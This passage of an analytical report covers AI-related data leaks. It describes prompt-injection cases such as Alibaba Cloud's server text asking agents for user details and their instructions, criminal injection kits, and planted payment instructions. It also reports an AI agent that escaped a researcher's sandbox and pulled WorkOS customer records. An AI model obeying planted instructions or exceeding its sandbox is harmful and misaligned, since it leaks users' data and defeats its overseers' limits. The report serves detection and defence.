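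Both searches also depended on familiar wording. A list of well-known phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, as Microsoft's classifier did. Khodayari and colleagues name other blind spots, including instructions in images or in languages other than English, and sites that show the planted text only to certain agents, so they treat their count as a minimum. Skilled attackers have more reason than pranksters to avoid well-known phrases, so the searches probably missed a larger share of their attempts. As a result, the attackers in both studies may look less skilled than attackers are in general.

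Google and Microsoft are much better placed to study email, because they run two of the largest mail services and already filter messages for planted instructions. A count of what those filters catch in real mail would be more useful than another search of the web, though it would exclude whatever they miss.

### Money, and tools for sale

In some of the attempts that researchers have found on the web, the attackers wanted money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's study and one by the security company Forcepoint, which found hidden text with instructions for agents on how to make a PayPal payment. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets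 AI Agents* that in July the security company Zscaler found sites designed to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

Criminal forums provide better evidence of interest in stealing data. *Notes from Underground*, published in July by the email-security company Proofpoint, describes advertisements for tools that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Several of the samples were meant to make an agent hand over financial files or passwords. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the story to a wider audience in August, but it relies on Proofpoint's research and so doesn't confirm it independently.

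The advertised tools may not work. Proofpoint calls them experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF files as the seller intended. It had not yet seen criminals use such hidden text regularly or on a large scale. The one concrete case it cites from real use comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A scam page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. This was attempted fraud, and no private data was at stake.

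### Alibaba Cloud's questions to agents

The clearest recent attempt to get private data from agents came from Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud-computing provider. At the start of December 2026, a developer reported on a Chinese forum that the company was answering an agent's routine queries with instructions for the agent (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

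The agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services with typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, some queries began to fail. Instead of an answer, the agent received a long request in English for information the queries didn't require: the user's login name and email address, the computer's public network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and instructions.

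The developer repeated the requests with a separate program, and its checks indicated that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's servers, not from a tampered copy of the tool. The text appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying string. After a small change to that string, the developer got ordinary error messages again. The developer ran these tests on one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud has since confirmed that it sent such prompts.

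On 2 December Alibaba Cloud said that the prompts asking for details of an agent's environment were a security measure. It said that a user's agent had made requests at a high rate, which triggered a rule against automated abuse. Under that rule, the company blocked the requests and asked for the details to help it tell suspicious traffic from ordinary use. It said it would use them only for security. It also said that in future it would take countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts.

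The explanation is plausible, since cloud providers have to deal with automated abuse, and many of the site owners in Khodayari and colleagues' study also planted text to expose AI visitors. But Alibaba Cloud questioned the customer's agent when it could have asked the customer. The agent might have answered without telling anyone, and an agent's instructions can be confidential. The explanation also doesn't fully explain why a single request brought the text back in one of the developer's tests. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left a trace tied to the developer's setup.

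The developer gave Alibaba Cloud none of the information, and there is no sign that anyone else's agent did. The company has not said whether it received any. The developer had a reason to look because the queries failed. If the service had returned the right answers with the questions attached, the developer might never have read the questions. Neither web search could have found this text, because the servers sent it only in reply to requests that seemed to come from a particular program.

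### Reports of theft that don't hold up

Some publications already describe thefts as if they had occurred. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, Freestone (2026) says attackers are using the method against deployed AI systems, and lists stolen data and credentials as the result. Freestone attributes this to Google and Forcepoint, but Google's study describes text on web pages and identifies no agent that followed it and no one who lost data.

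Official-looking records can contain the same mistake. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says someone exploited flaws in Microsoft and Salesforce agents and data got out. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, says security researchers found the flaws, which could have let attackers take customers' data, and that both companies have fixed them. If Aviatrix is right, the OECD entry reports a research demonstration as a real theft.

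In *メールを介したプロンプトインジェクション攻撃が企業のAIを標的にする仕組みと、それが重要な理由*, a Japanese-language post for the security company Darktrace, Addison (2026) wrote in May that confirmed cases of harm from prompt injection were still very few. Those cases may not involve data theft, since harm can also mean a fraudulent payment or a scam advertisement that passed a review.

### "No evidence of exploitation"

When companies and journalists report a flaw, they often say there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. A typical case is GitLost, a flaw that researchers at Noma Security found in GitHub's service for running agents on software projects (Levi, *GitLost*). A stranger's post in an organisation's public project could make an agent reveal data from that organisation's private projects. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, notes that nobody has reported confirmed exploitation.

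A statement like this could mean that GitHub searched its records and found nothing, or that nobody searched. A search could be quite informative for GitLost, because the agent posted the private data in a public comment, but it would be less informative for a flaw like EchoLeak, which made nothing public.

The value of silence can be calculated if each theft has the same chance *d* of coming to light, independently of the others. The chance that *n* thefts all go undetected is then

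(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| Number of thefts | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |

If only 1% of thefts become public, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 thefts would, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened. If half of all thefts become public, the chance that none of ten would is about 0.1%, so the lack of reports is good evidence that there have been fewer than ten, though it doesn't rule out one or two.

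*d* could plausibly be as low as 1%, because someone has to notice the theft, trace it to the planted text and then make it public. With invented chances of 30%, 20% and 20% for these steps, *d* would be 1.2%. If *d* were 1%, about 300 thefts would have to occur before the chance of no public report fell to 5%.

The formula can also make a lack of detected thefts look more reassuring than it is, because a single gap in monitoring may hide many thefts. Suppose a provider's log has a 50% chance of recording every theft of a certain kind and a 50% chance of recording none of them. Each theft has a 50% chance of detection, but the chance that all ten go undetected is also 50%, not the 0.1% the formula gives. The gap in Copilot's audit log may have had this effect, since it could have hidden the same evidence from many customers at once.

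### Easier ways to steal

One explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that criminals rarely try prompt injection. Proofpoint speculates that they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google says that such attacks used to be difficult, and that even compromised AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. Someone who emails planted instructions usually doesn't know which tools the recipient's agent has, or whether the recipient will ask a question that makes the agent read the email. The newest models also resist most of the planted instructions in standard tests.

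Criminals do use AI agents, but in the known cases the attackers mostly run the agents themselves. None of the methods described here requires a victim's agent to follow instructions in a stranger's email. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports on one financially motivated attacker who used agents of their own. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an attacker's agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a 67% rise in talk of AI agents on criminal forums. Other criminals place malicious toolsets in open-source repositories, where people may install them, according to research by the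 security company ESET reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). Thieves who want prompts can copy them in bulk from a badly protected hosting company.

Google expects injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the cost of attacks.

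### Thefts that nobody recognises

The other explanation is that some thefts have succeeded without anyone recognising them. Ordinary security software can find little wrong with the planted text. Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026) describes a test email with no malware, no malicious links and no problem with the sender's reputation. Darktrace's own product caught it from its unusual language and context, a result the company has an interest in publicising. Proofpoint ran one of the criminals' PDF files through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and none flagged it. One of the calendar invitations also contained an instruction for the agent to delete the planted text afterwards.

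A recent incident at WorkOS, a software company, suggests that companies notice when an agent takes data in bulk. The incident didn't involve planted text. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), a researcher was testing an AI agent built for hacking when it left its closed environment and got into one of WorkOS's internal sales tools. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when the agent retrieved customer records in bulk and the number of queries jumped. An agent that sends a stranger the price of one bid wouldn't cause such a jump.

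Investigators may also attribute a theft to the wrong cause. If planted text in an email makes an agent reveal a password and the thief logs in with it a month later, the log will show a successful login with a valid password. Investigators could reasonably conclude that the password was stolen some other way and never look at the email. The architecture firm might not learn of a theft at all, only that a rival had bid slightly less.

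This convincingly explains how a single theft could stay hidden, but a mass campaign would be much harder to hide because failed attempts can also produce warnings. The commercial models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests pointed out the planted instruction in about 25% of trials. If every attempt had that chance of producing a warning, 20 attempts would all go without one only about 0.3% of the time. Well-written instructions would cause fewer warnings, and many users would ignore them, but among thousands of recipients somebody would probably report one. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not yet stolen data this way on a large scale, most likely because they have easier methods, but it is weak evidence against targeted thefts, such as one carefully written email sent to one firm.

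## Which tests and alarms can reveal a leak?

A company can improve its chance of noticing data theft with tools that look for the wording of sensitive data, unusual activity, the use of a planted secret, or traces of a text in a model's weights. Nearly all of these tools need preparation, so a company that first considers them after a leak may find that the evidence was never created.

### Data loss prevention

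Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks outgoing text for content the organisation wants to keep internal. It can run in the browser, elsewhere on the employee's computer, or at a gateway that handles the company's web traffic.

| Method | What the software looks for | What it tends to miss | A typical false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern | Text in a fixed format, such as a payment card number | A business plan, a diagnosis or anything else without a fixed format | An order number with the same number of digits |
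| Fingerprint | Runs of words from a file that the organisation has registered as sensitive | Paraphrases, translations and files that nobody registered | A standard clause that also appears in public contracts |
| Trained model | Text that seems sensitive in its context | Specialist jargon that the model hasn't met | A harmless sentence about a sensitive subject |

Pattern matching works best on numbers with a built-in check. Card issuers calculate the last digit of a card number from the others, so the software can dismiss about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. To fingerprint a registered document, the software divides it into overlapping runs of, say, five words and stores a short code for each run. It then does the same with the outgoing text and counts the matching codes. If somebody changes every fifth word, none of the runs will match. Neither method would catch an architect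 who gives away a bid by asking a chatbot whether "a bit over four million" is too much for a school.

Pattern-based products raise many false alarms on free-form prompts, according to *SafeGPT* (2026), partly because they can't distinguish a reference to a company secret from a harmless mention of the same thing. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway that tries to account for context by combining pattern rules with a detection model. The model runs on the company's side, so the gateway inspects text before any outside provider receives it. Accuracy varies with the type of data, so a single error rate would mean little. Depending on the task, the gateway blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic stand-ins, such as an invented card number. When it uses stand-ins, it restores the originals in the answer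 so that the employee still gets a usable reply.

Adding a model can also trade false alarms for missed attacks. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), rule-based scanners for planted instructions raised too many alarms, while general-purpose language models raised fewer but missed most of the subtle attacks. Those models had only minimal instructions and are no longer current, so newer ones with better instructions might do better.

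Even perfect matching would help only where the software can read the text. Browsers encrypt what they send to a chatbot, so equipment on the company's network can normally detect which site an employee visits but not what the employee types. On computers it manages, the company can decrypt the traffic at the gateway or read the text in the browser before encryption, but it can do neither on an employee's own phone. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) lists personal devices, encrypted channels and compromised accounts among the easy ways around DLP. It adds that a company that suspects an upload often can't determine whether a particular document went to a particular AI service.

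When an alarm works, someone still has to find out what happened. In the CISA case, the acting director reviewed his ChatGPT uploads with senior officials, according to press reports that US Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) quoted in a letter to him. An employee who has left the company or fears dismissal might be less helpful.

*Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey by BlackFog, which sells software against data theft. About 47% of security leaders reported such exposure, and BlackFog found that companies lacked a clear view of the data that staff share, even with approved tools. If that is right, the 47% could well be too low, because respondents can report only the exposures they know about.

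### Logs and unusual activity

To reconstruct a leak, an investigator has to connect a request to the files the agent opened, and those files to the place where the data went. If these entries are in three separate logs, they need a shared identifier, such as a task number. Each entry should also give the time, the account and the exact version of the file. Entries for tool calls should include the details as well as the tool's name, because "sent a message" is of little use without the recipient. The logs should also record changes to permissions and to the logging itself, and the agent should not be able to delete any entries.

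*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) recommends several steps after company data has gone into a public AI app, including verifying the exposure and preserving the evidence. Preserving the evidence can conflict with an employee's instinct to delete the chat. If the employee used a private account, the chat history may be the only accessible record of what was shared, so it makes sense to save a copy before deleting anything.

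When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the employer depends on the provider's log to see what the agent did. A complete log is rarely misleading about this, but an incomplete one can be, as with the gap in Copilot's audit log. Even a complete log can't show whether the manager wanted a disclosure or a stranger's email caused it.

Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for an account, such as how many records it opens in a day, and flags large departures as suspicious. This works well for detecting bulk copying, as at WorkOS, but would miss a single bid sent in one message.

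A more sensitive setting would catch smaller leaks but also raise more false alarms. The average organisation in Netskope's data sends 18,000 prompts a month. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 180 false alarms, which would take 30 hours to check at ten minutes each. Staff who find no leak in the first hundred alarms may check later ones less carefully.

### Secrets that nobody should use

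A canary avoids most of this sorting because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The architecture firm could create a login for an empty account and leave it in a file next to its bids. If anyone tries to log in, somebody or something has read that file. The firm can do this without an AI provider's help, and a false alarm is unlikely unless a curious employee or a security scanner tries the password. Dragos used the same idea on a much larger scale to find compromised hosting companies.

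The canary would not detect a competitor who wants only the price of the bid. Its alarm shows when someone used the canary, which may be weeks after the theft. Some canaries are files that send their owner an alert when somebody opens them, but Raz and colleagues point out that these fail when an AI service strips out active content or the reader is offline.

Individuals can run a simple leak test by giving each company a different email address. If strangers send advertising to an address that only the dentist had, the dentist or one of the dentist's suppliers probably leaked it. The test doesn't show whether a language model was involved.

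### Measuring memorisation with a planted number

Developers can also plant canaries in training data to find out how much a model memorises. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure for this called exposure. The developer picks a secret at random from a known set of possibilities, adds it to the training data and trains the model. Afterwards, the developer computes the probability that the model gives to every possible secret in the set and ranks them. If *R* is the number of possible secrets and *r* is the rank of the planted one, then

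exposure = log₂ *R* − log₂ *r*.

For a nine-digit number, *R* is a billion and log₂ *R* is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log₂ *r* is zero, so the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. Someone following the model's ranking would then guess the number on the first try, instead of needing about 500 million tries on average without the model. At rank 1,000, the exposure would be about 20 bits. A number the model has never seen would be equally likely to have any rank, so half of such numbers would have an exposure below 1 bit.

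Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small model, of about 600,000 parameters, trained on five megabytes of financial news. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data, and the trained model ranked that number as the most likely of a billion possibilities. It was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed in one digit. Yet the most likely first digit was 0. A tester who chose the most likely digit at each step would therefore have got a different number and might have concluded that the secret was safe.

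This sensitivity is the main advantage of exposure over tests that look only at output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes in fine-tuning data and uses exposure to detect slight memorisation, even when the model's responses never contain the code. Partly memorised text can still leak. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, recovered some ten-token passages for which the model's first choice was wrong at one or two positions, though this required the model's token probabilities and a second model for comparison.

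The method has also worked on a commercial product, Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in its training data, each between one and 10,000 times. The phrases planted least often left no measurable trace. Even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only about 10 bits, which put the phrase in the top thousandth of the alternatives but far from first. The results helped the developers decide how to limit what the model could learn from rare sequences.

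Exposure values are comparable only when the secrets come from sets of the same size. An exposure of 13.3 bits is the maximum for a four-digit PIN and means the model ranks it first, but a nine-digit number with the same exposure ranks only about 100,000th. Planted numbers show how well a model retains a given kind of text after a given number of copies, but not whether it has memorised a particular patient's letter.

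Normally only the developer can run this test, but outsiders can plant canaries in what they publish. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit identifier to each article. The chance that an identifier the model has never seen ranks among the top *k* of *R* possibilities is at most *k*/*R*. For the top 1,000 of a billion, that is one in a million. The publisher can state this false-alarm rate without knowing the developer's training data, provided that the identifier was random. The publisher still needs access to the model's probabilities, and the test may fail to detect an article that the model saw only once.

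### Documents that an AI service could recognise

Raz and colleagues propose a canary that works at upload. An organisation hides an identifier in a document's text, and the AI service checks for such identifiers before its model processes the text. If the service finds one, it can block the upload or alert the owner. The identifier is copied along with the text, so in principle this would work even when an employee pastes the document into a personal account on a personal phone, where DLP can't detect the leak.

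In the first version, software marks an existing document with invisible characters, unusual spaces and non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones. In the second, a language model writes a decoy document whose choice of words encodes the identifier, and software adds some of the same hidden characters. The identifiers in both versions almost always survived copying, pasting and routine clean-up. After software stripped out the hidden characters, the decoys' identifiers were still recoverable in 97% of tests. Neither version's identifiers survived when a language model rewrote the text. Taking a screenshot or retyping a paragraph would presumably remove the invisible marks too.

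For this to work, providers would have to check every incoming text, which takes less than a millisecond for hidden characters and roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for marks in the wording. They would also have to store either an up-to-date list of each organisation's identifiers or a public key for verifying identifiers without a list. Somebody would have to decide whom to notify and how. Raz and colleagues leave the notification system and key distribution for others to work out, though these may be the hardest parts because competing companies would have to agree on them.

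False matches should be extremely rare. The researchers found none in 800 trials on unmarked text, but that alone shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.4%. A stronger argument is that a random 128-bit identifier has a negligible chance of matching any of ten million registered ones. A true match can still be a nuisance, for instance when an employee has a good reason to upload a marked contract to an approved account.

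An organisation could also run the check itself, on a proxy between its computers and the AI services it uses. In a simulated attack that tested this, ransomware used a language model to identify which stolen files were valuable. The proxy recognised a marked file and cut the ransomware off before it encrypted anything. A thief who runs a model on private hardware would avoid the check.

### Was this text in the training data?

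Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. It relies on the increase, usually small, in the probability a model gives a text after training on it. But a model also gives a high probability to unseen text that is easy to predict, so the strongest tests compare the model with reference models that did not train on the text.

Researchers often report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training text higher than a random outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Some early results were misleadingly good. A widely used benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting program that learned to recognise the older articles and identified 94.7% of them, with 5% false alarms,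 without consulting the model. When Wang and colleagues drew both sets from the same shuffled data, none of six published tests did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Larger models are somewhat easier to test. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on the OLMo 2 family, whose training data is public. The best average AUC was 0.68, and accuracy stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion parameters. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models and still got an AUC below 0.7 under normal training conditions. They also found no correlation between how easily a test recognises a text and how easily somebody can extract it, so a correct positive result doesn't mean that strangers can get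 the text out.

In the most informative experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, some 50 billion tokens, after inserting 7,814 documents. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair of similar ones. They could then compare their model with the one from the developer's own run of that stage, which was identical apart from the replaced text. Nobody testing for a leak in practice has such a comparison. For documents that the model saw once, the test for whether a document had been inserted had an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with a refined score.

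Some kinds of text were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. This matters for privacy because ordinary people are more likely to have written forum posts than papers. The 52% still required the near-perfect comparison model. Across all sources, separate thresholds caught 16.5% with that model, 8.2% with a model retrained from the public recipe and 2.8% with an earlier public version of OLMo 2. Repetition made text much easier to detect, just as it increases memorisation. The test caught 79% of papers that the model had seen eight times, though this figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs.

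Groups of documents are far easier to test than single ones. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document in each pair. A publisher or a hospital can therefore use this method to get some evidence of whether a model trained on its documents, if it has a good reference model and similar documents that it knows were not in the training data.

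#### What a positive result is worth

Suppose 1% of the texts being checked were in the training data, and the test flags 5% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, it correctly flags 5 of the 100 that were in the data and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. Only 5 of the 104 positive results, or about 5%, are correct.

In general, if *m* is the share of texts that were in the training data, *t* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, a positive result is correct with probability

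*mt* / (*mt* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

How often a positive result is right depends heavily on *m*, the share of candidates that were in the training data. Banaei and colleagues calculate that a positive result from their test would be right 0.8% of the time if *m* were 0.2%, 17% of the time if it were 5%, and 79% of the time if it were 50%.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether the developer used one old forum post, and she thinks the chance is 50%. A positive result from the test with 5% detection raises that to 83%, but she will probably get a negative result, which lowers it only to 49%. She would learn more from finding out whether the forum was in a public web archive that developers use.

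She is also unlikely to get access to a test this good. She has only one finished model and cannot train others for comparison, which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls the most realistic situation. An ordinary chatbot shows her only text, and *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that tests restricted to output text mostly did worse than those that also use probabilities. She could not convince a court with the result either. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can establish the false-alarm rate for a commercial model, because that would require knowing how the same model would behave if it had not been trained on the text. Writing too recent to be in the training data is not a fair comparison, since it differs in style and subject. Even an unpublished draft of the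 same text is a poor comparison, because other people may have quoted the published version, and the model may have learned it from them. If she could get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, that would be much better evidence.

### Scanning for passwords

Passwords and access keys are the easiest secrets to search for. Many services begin their keys with fixed characters, and the rest of a key looks more random than ordinary text. Anyone can scan public code for such strings, a company can scan its private projects, and a provider could scan prompts or logs. The scanner can then check with the issuing service whether a key still works, which removes most false alarms. About one in six of the exposed secrets GitGuardian found in connection with Claude Code still worked, though the others may have worked when first exposed.

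Scanners can miss a password that is just a word and a year, because it has no recognisable format. They can also miss secrets in screenshots unless they read text in images. They can search only where they have access, so a key in a thief's private collection stays hidden until the thief uses it.

Finding an exposed key is useful even when it happens late, because the owner can cancel the key and, if the service keeps logs, check whether a stranger used it. A bank can also replace a leaked card number, and people can move house if their address leaks, though moving is expensive. A patient can't cancel or replace a leaked diagnosis, or check how others have used it. For facts like these, an alarm after the disclosure mainly helps people prepare for the consequences, so software that stops the text before it leaves is more useful than a scanner that finds it afterwards.

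### The privacy cost of monitoring

Stopping or investigating a leak often requires reading what people type. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a NordLayer product that shows an employer its staff's AI tools, prompts and agents in one view, which could help the employer find shadow AI. But people also ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and whether to leave their job, sometimes on a work computer, and the IT department could see those questions. Marked documents pose a milder privacy problem, because an alert could reveal to the employer what someone did on a private account.

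A store of prompts is also worth stealing, as the intrusion at Together AI showed. An employer that logs every prompt in full builds a similar store of its own secrets, including passwords and client details that staff should never have pasted. If the architecture firm's DLP software catches the price of the school bid and saves the prompt as evidence, it creates another copy of the price that could be stolen.

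A company can reduce this risk by masking sensitive values before it stores a prompt and by restricting who can read the log. It can also store a short code calculated from each uploaded file instead of the file itself. An investigator can later use the code to confirm that a particular file went out, but changing a single comma in the file produces a different code, and the investigator can't use the code to recover what an employee typed alongside the file. If the company deletes prompts after 30 days, an intruder can steal at most a month of them, but an investigator who learns of a leak six months later won't have the prompts from when it happened.

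## When must the people affected be told?

A notice that the law obliges an organisation to send may be people's last chance to learn that their data have leaked. Without one, they may see only a consequence that they can't trace. In 2025, people in the Netherlands got scam emails on their birthdays that seemed to come from the cosmetics company Rituals. The Dutch data protection regulator's annual report on breaches, *AI vergroot risico’s rond phishing en datalekken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), quotes Rituals' finance chief as saying that an investigation had ruled out a leak from the company's own systems. The recipients knew that somebody had their email address and date of birth, but not which organisation should have warned them.

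The people affected are generally told about a leak only if someone else discovers it first. The law can require a hospital to tell patients about a leak it has found, but the deadlines mostly run from the discovery, so no one has to notify patients if the leak is never discovered.

### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, quotes the law's definition of a breach in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads, accidentally or otherwise, to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The price of the architecture firm's school bid is not personal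 data, so if its agent leaked only that, the firm would not have to notify anyone under the GDPR.

Article 33 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, places the main duty to report a breach on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It can send the details in stages. A processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay, but the article sets no deadline in hours. The controller must also document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

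Article 34 covers notice to the people affected and sets a higher threshold. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that the controller has to inform them only if the risk to them is high. Even then, if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, Article 34 allows a public announcement instead. A hospital can therefore record a breach in its internal register, and even report it to the regulator, without any patient hearing of it.

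Much depends on when a controller is "aware" of a breach, which the EDPB defines as being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The GDPR also requires controllers to have measures in place for detecting breaches, so an organisation that keeps no logs may be breaking the law. But a regulator could act on this only after learning that something had gone wrong. The three hosting companies in the Dragos experiment didn't know about their intruders until Dragos told them, so they had nothing to report before then.

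Poor logs can also make a notice misleading. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a ransomware attack on an IT company whose logs were too limited to show which data the attacker had taken. The company relied on the attacker's account of what was stolen, and some of its customers wrongly concluded that their data was safe. The regulator made the company inform them again, and it advises organisations in doubt to assume the worst. That advice is sensible, but it only helps organisations that know about an attack.

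Organisations that know of a breach may still fail to tell the people affected. *Too many firms are not coming clean about hacking says watchdog* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports the Dutch regulator's finding that hacked organisations underestimate the risk to people in seven cases out of ten.

These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the current definition of personal data. Talks with the European Parliament come next, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) notes that no obligation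 has changed yet. An extra day would make little difference to an undetected leak. A higher threshold would matter more, because regulators would hear about fewer of the minor breaches that might reveal a pattern.

### Three leaks under these rules

*Caution* (2024), from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes an employee of a general practice who entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, and an employee of a telecoms company who entered a file that included customers' addresses. The regulator counts entering data this way as a data breach if the employee broke the employer's rules. If the employer's policy allows it, the regulator says there is no breach, though the use is often unlawful.

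Two practices could therefore send the same kind of record to the same provider, yet only the one that had banned chatbots would have a breach to report. The regulator tells organisations to avoid both situations, but a patient of the more permissive practice may never get a notice.

If the paste is a breach, the regulator says the employer must in many cases report it and tell the people affected. The employer still has to judge the risk, and the EDPB lets it consider how far it can trust the recipient. The risk is lower when a provider under a clear contract confirms that it has deleted the text than when the text went to an unknown app. The employer also has to recognise the paste as a breach, which employers and employees often fail to do, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. In the New South Wales case, about seven months passed between the upload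 and the public announcement.

Dutch breach statistics don't show how common such reports are, because they have no separate category for chatbots. Of the 39,407 breaches that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recorded for 2025, 25,189 (64%) concerned letters. Letters probably make up so much of the total partly because a stranger who opens one can call the sender, whereas when someone gives a chatbot the wrong file, there is no such recipient to report the mistake. The AI chapter of the regulator's report is about criminals who use AI for phishing.

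Extraction fits the rules less well. Suppose an unknown user gets a model to output a woman's private phone number. The developer would normally be the controller of its training data, but it may not know that this answer, among millions, contained a memorised number. It is also debatable whether this was a "breach of security" if the user only asked a question and the model answered. Even when researchers report an extraction, the developer may not know how to reach the person unless the leaked text includes an email address.

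An agent's disclosure is legally the clearest of the three. If planted instructions make the firm's agent send clients' home addresses to a stranger, that is an unauthorised disclosure of personal data, and the firm is the controller. In a 2026 answer to questions in the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government likewise counted access to private data through autonomous assistants as a data breach. The notification period starts only when the firm is reasonably certain of what happened. If the provider runs the agent as the firm's processor and spots the disclosure first, it has to tell the firm. A repaired flaw with no known victim, such as EchoLeak, requires no notice, because a vulnerability alone is not a breach.

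Reports can also be hard for the public to find. According to an earlier answer in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch regulator had received no report about Dutch users after a ChatGPT leak of conversations and payment details. Whether it should have received one depended partly on where OpenAI had its main establishment.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If a model's weights count as personal data, the developer has duties towards the people in the training data for as long as it keeps the model. Theft of the weights could then be a personal data breach, even if the thief never prompted the model. If the weights count as anonymous, the GDPR applies to the training and to the model's answers, but not to the weights themselves.

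The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 leaves the answer to a case-by-case test. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract that data directly from the model or that a user could get it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The test covers every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion gives no number for "very unlikely". The extraction studies found that the measured rate can rise severalfold when the tester allows more tries, so whether a developer passes could depend on how many tries it allows.

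The Hamburg data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. The commissioner argued that a model's weights record relations between fragments of words and contain no information about an identifiable person, so storing the model is not processing personal data. People could still exercise their rights over the model's inputs and outputs. This argument is persuasive for most of the training data, which leaves no recoverable copy, but much less so for a phone number that the model reliably completes.

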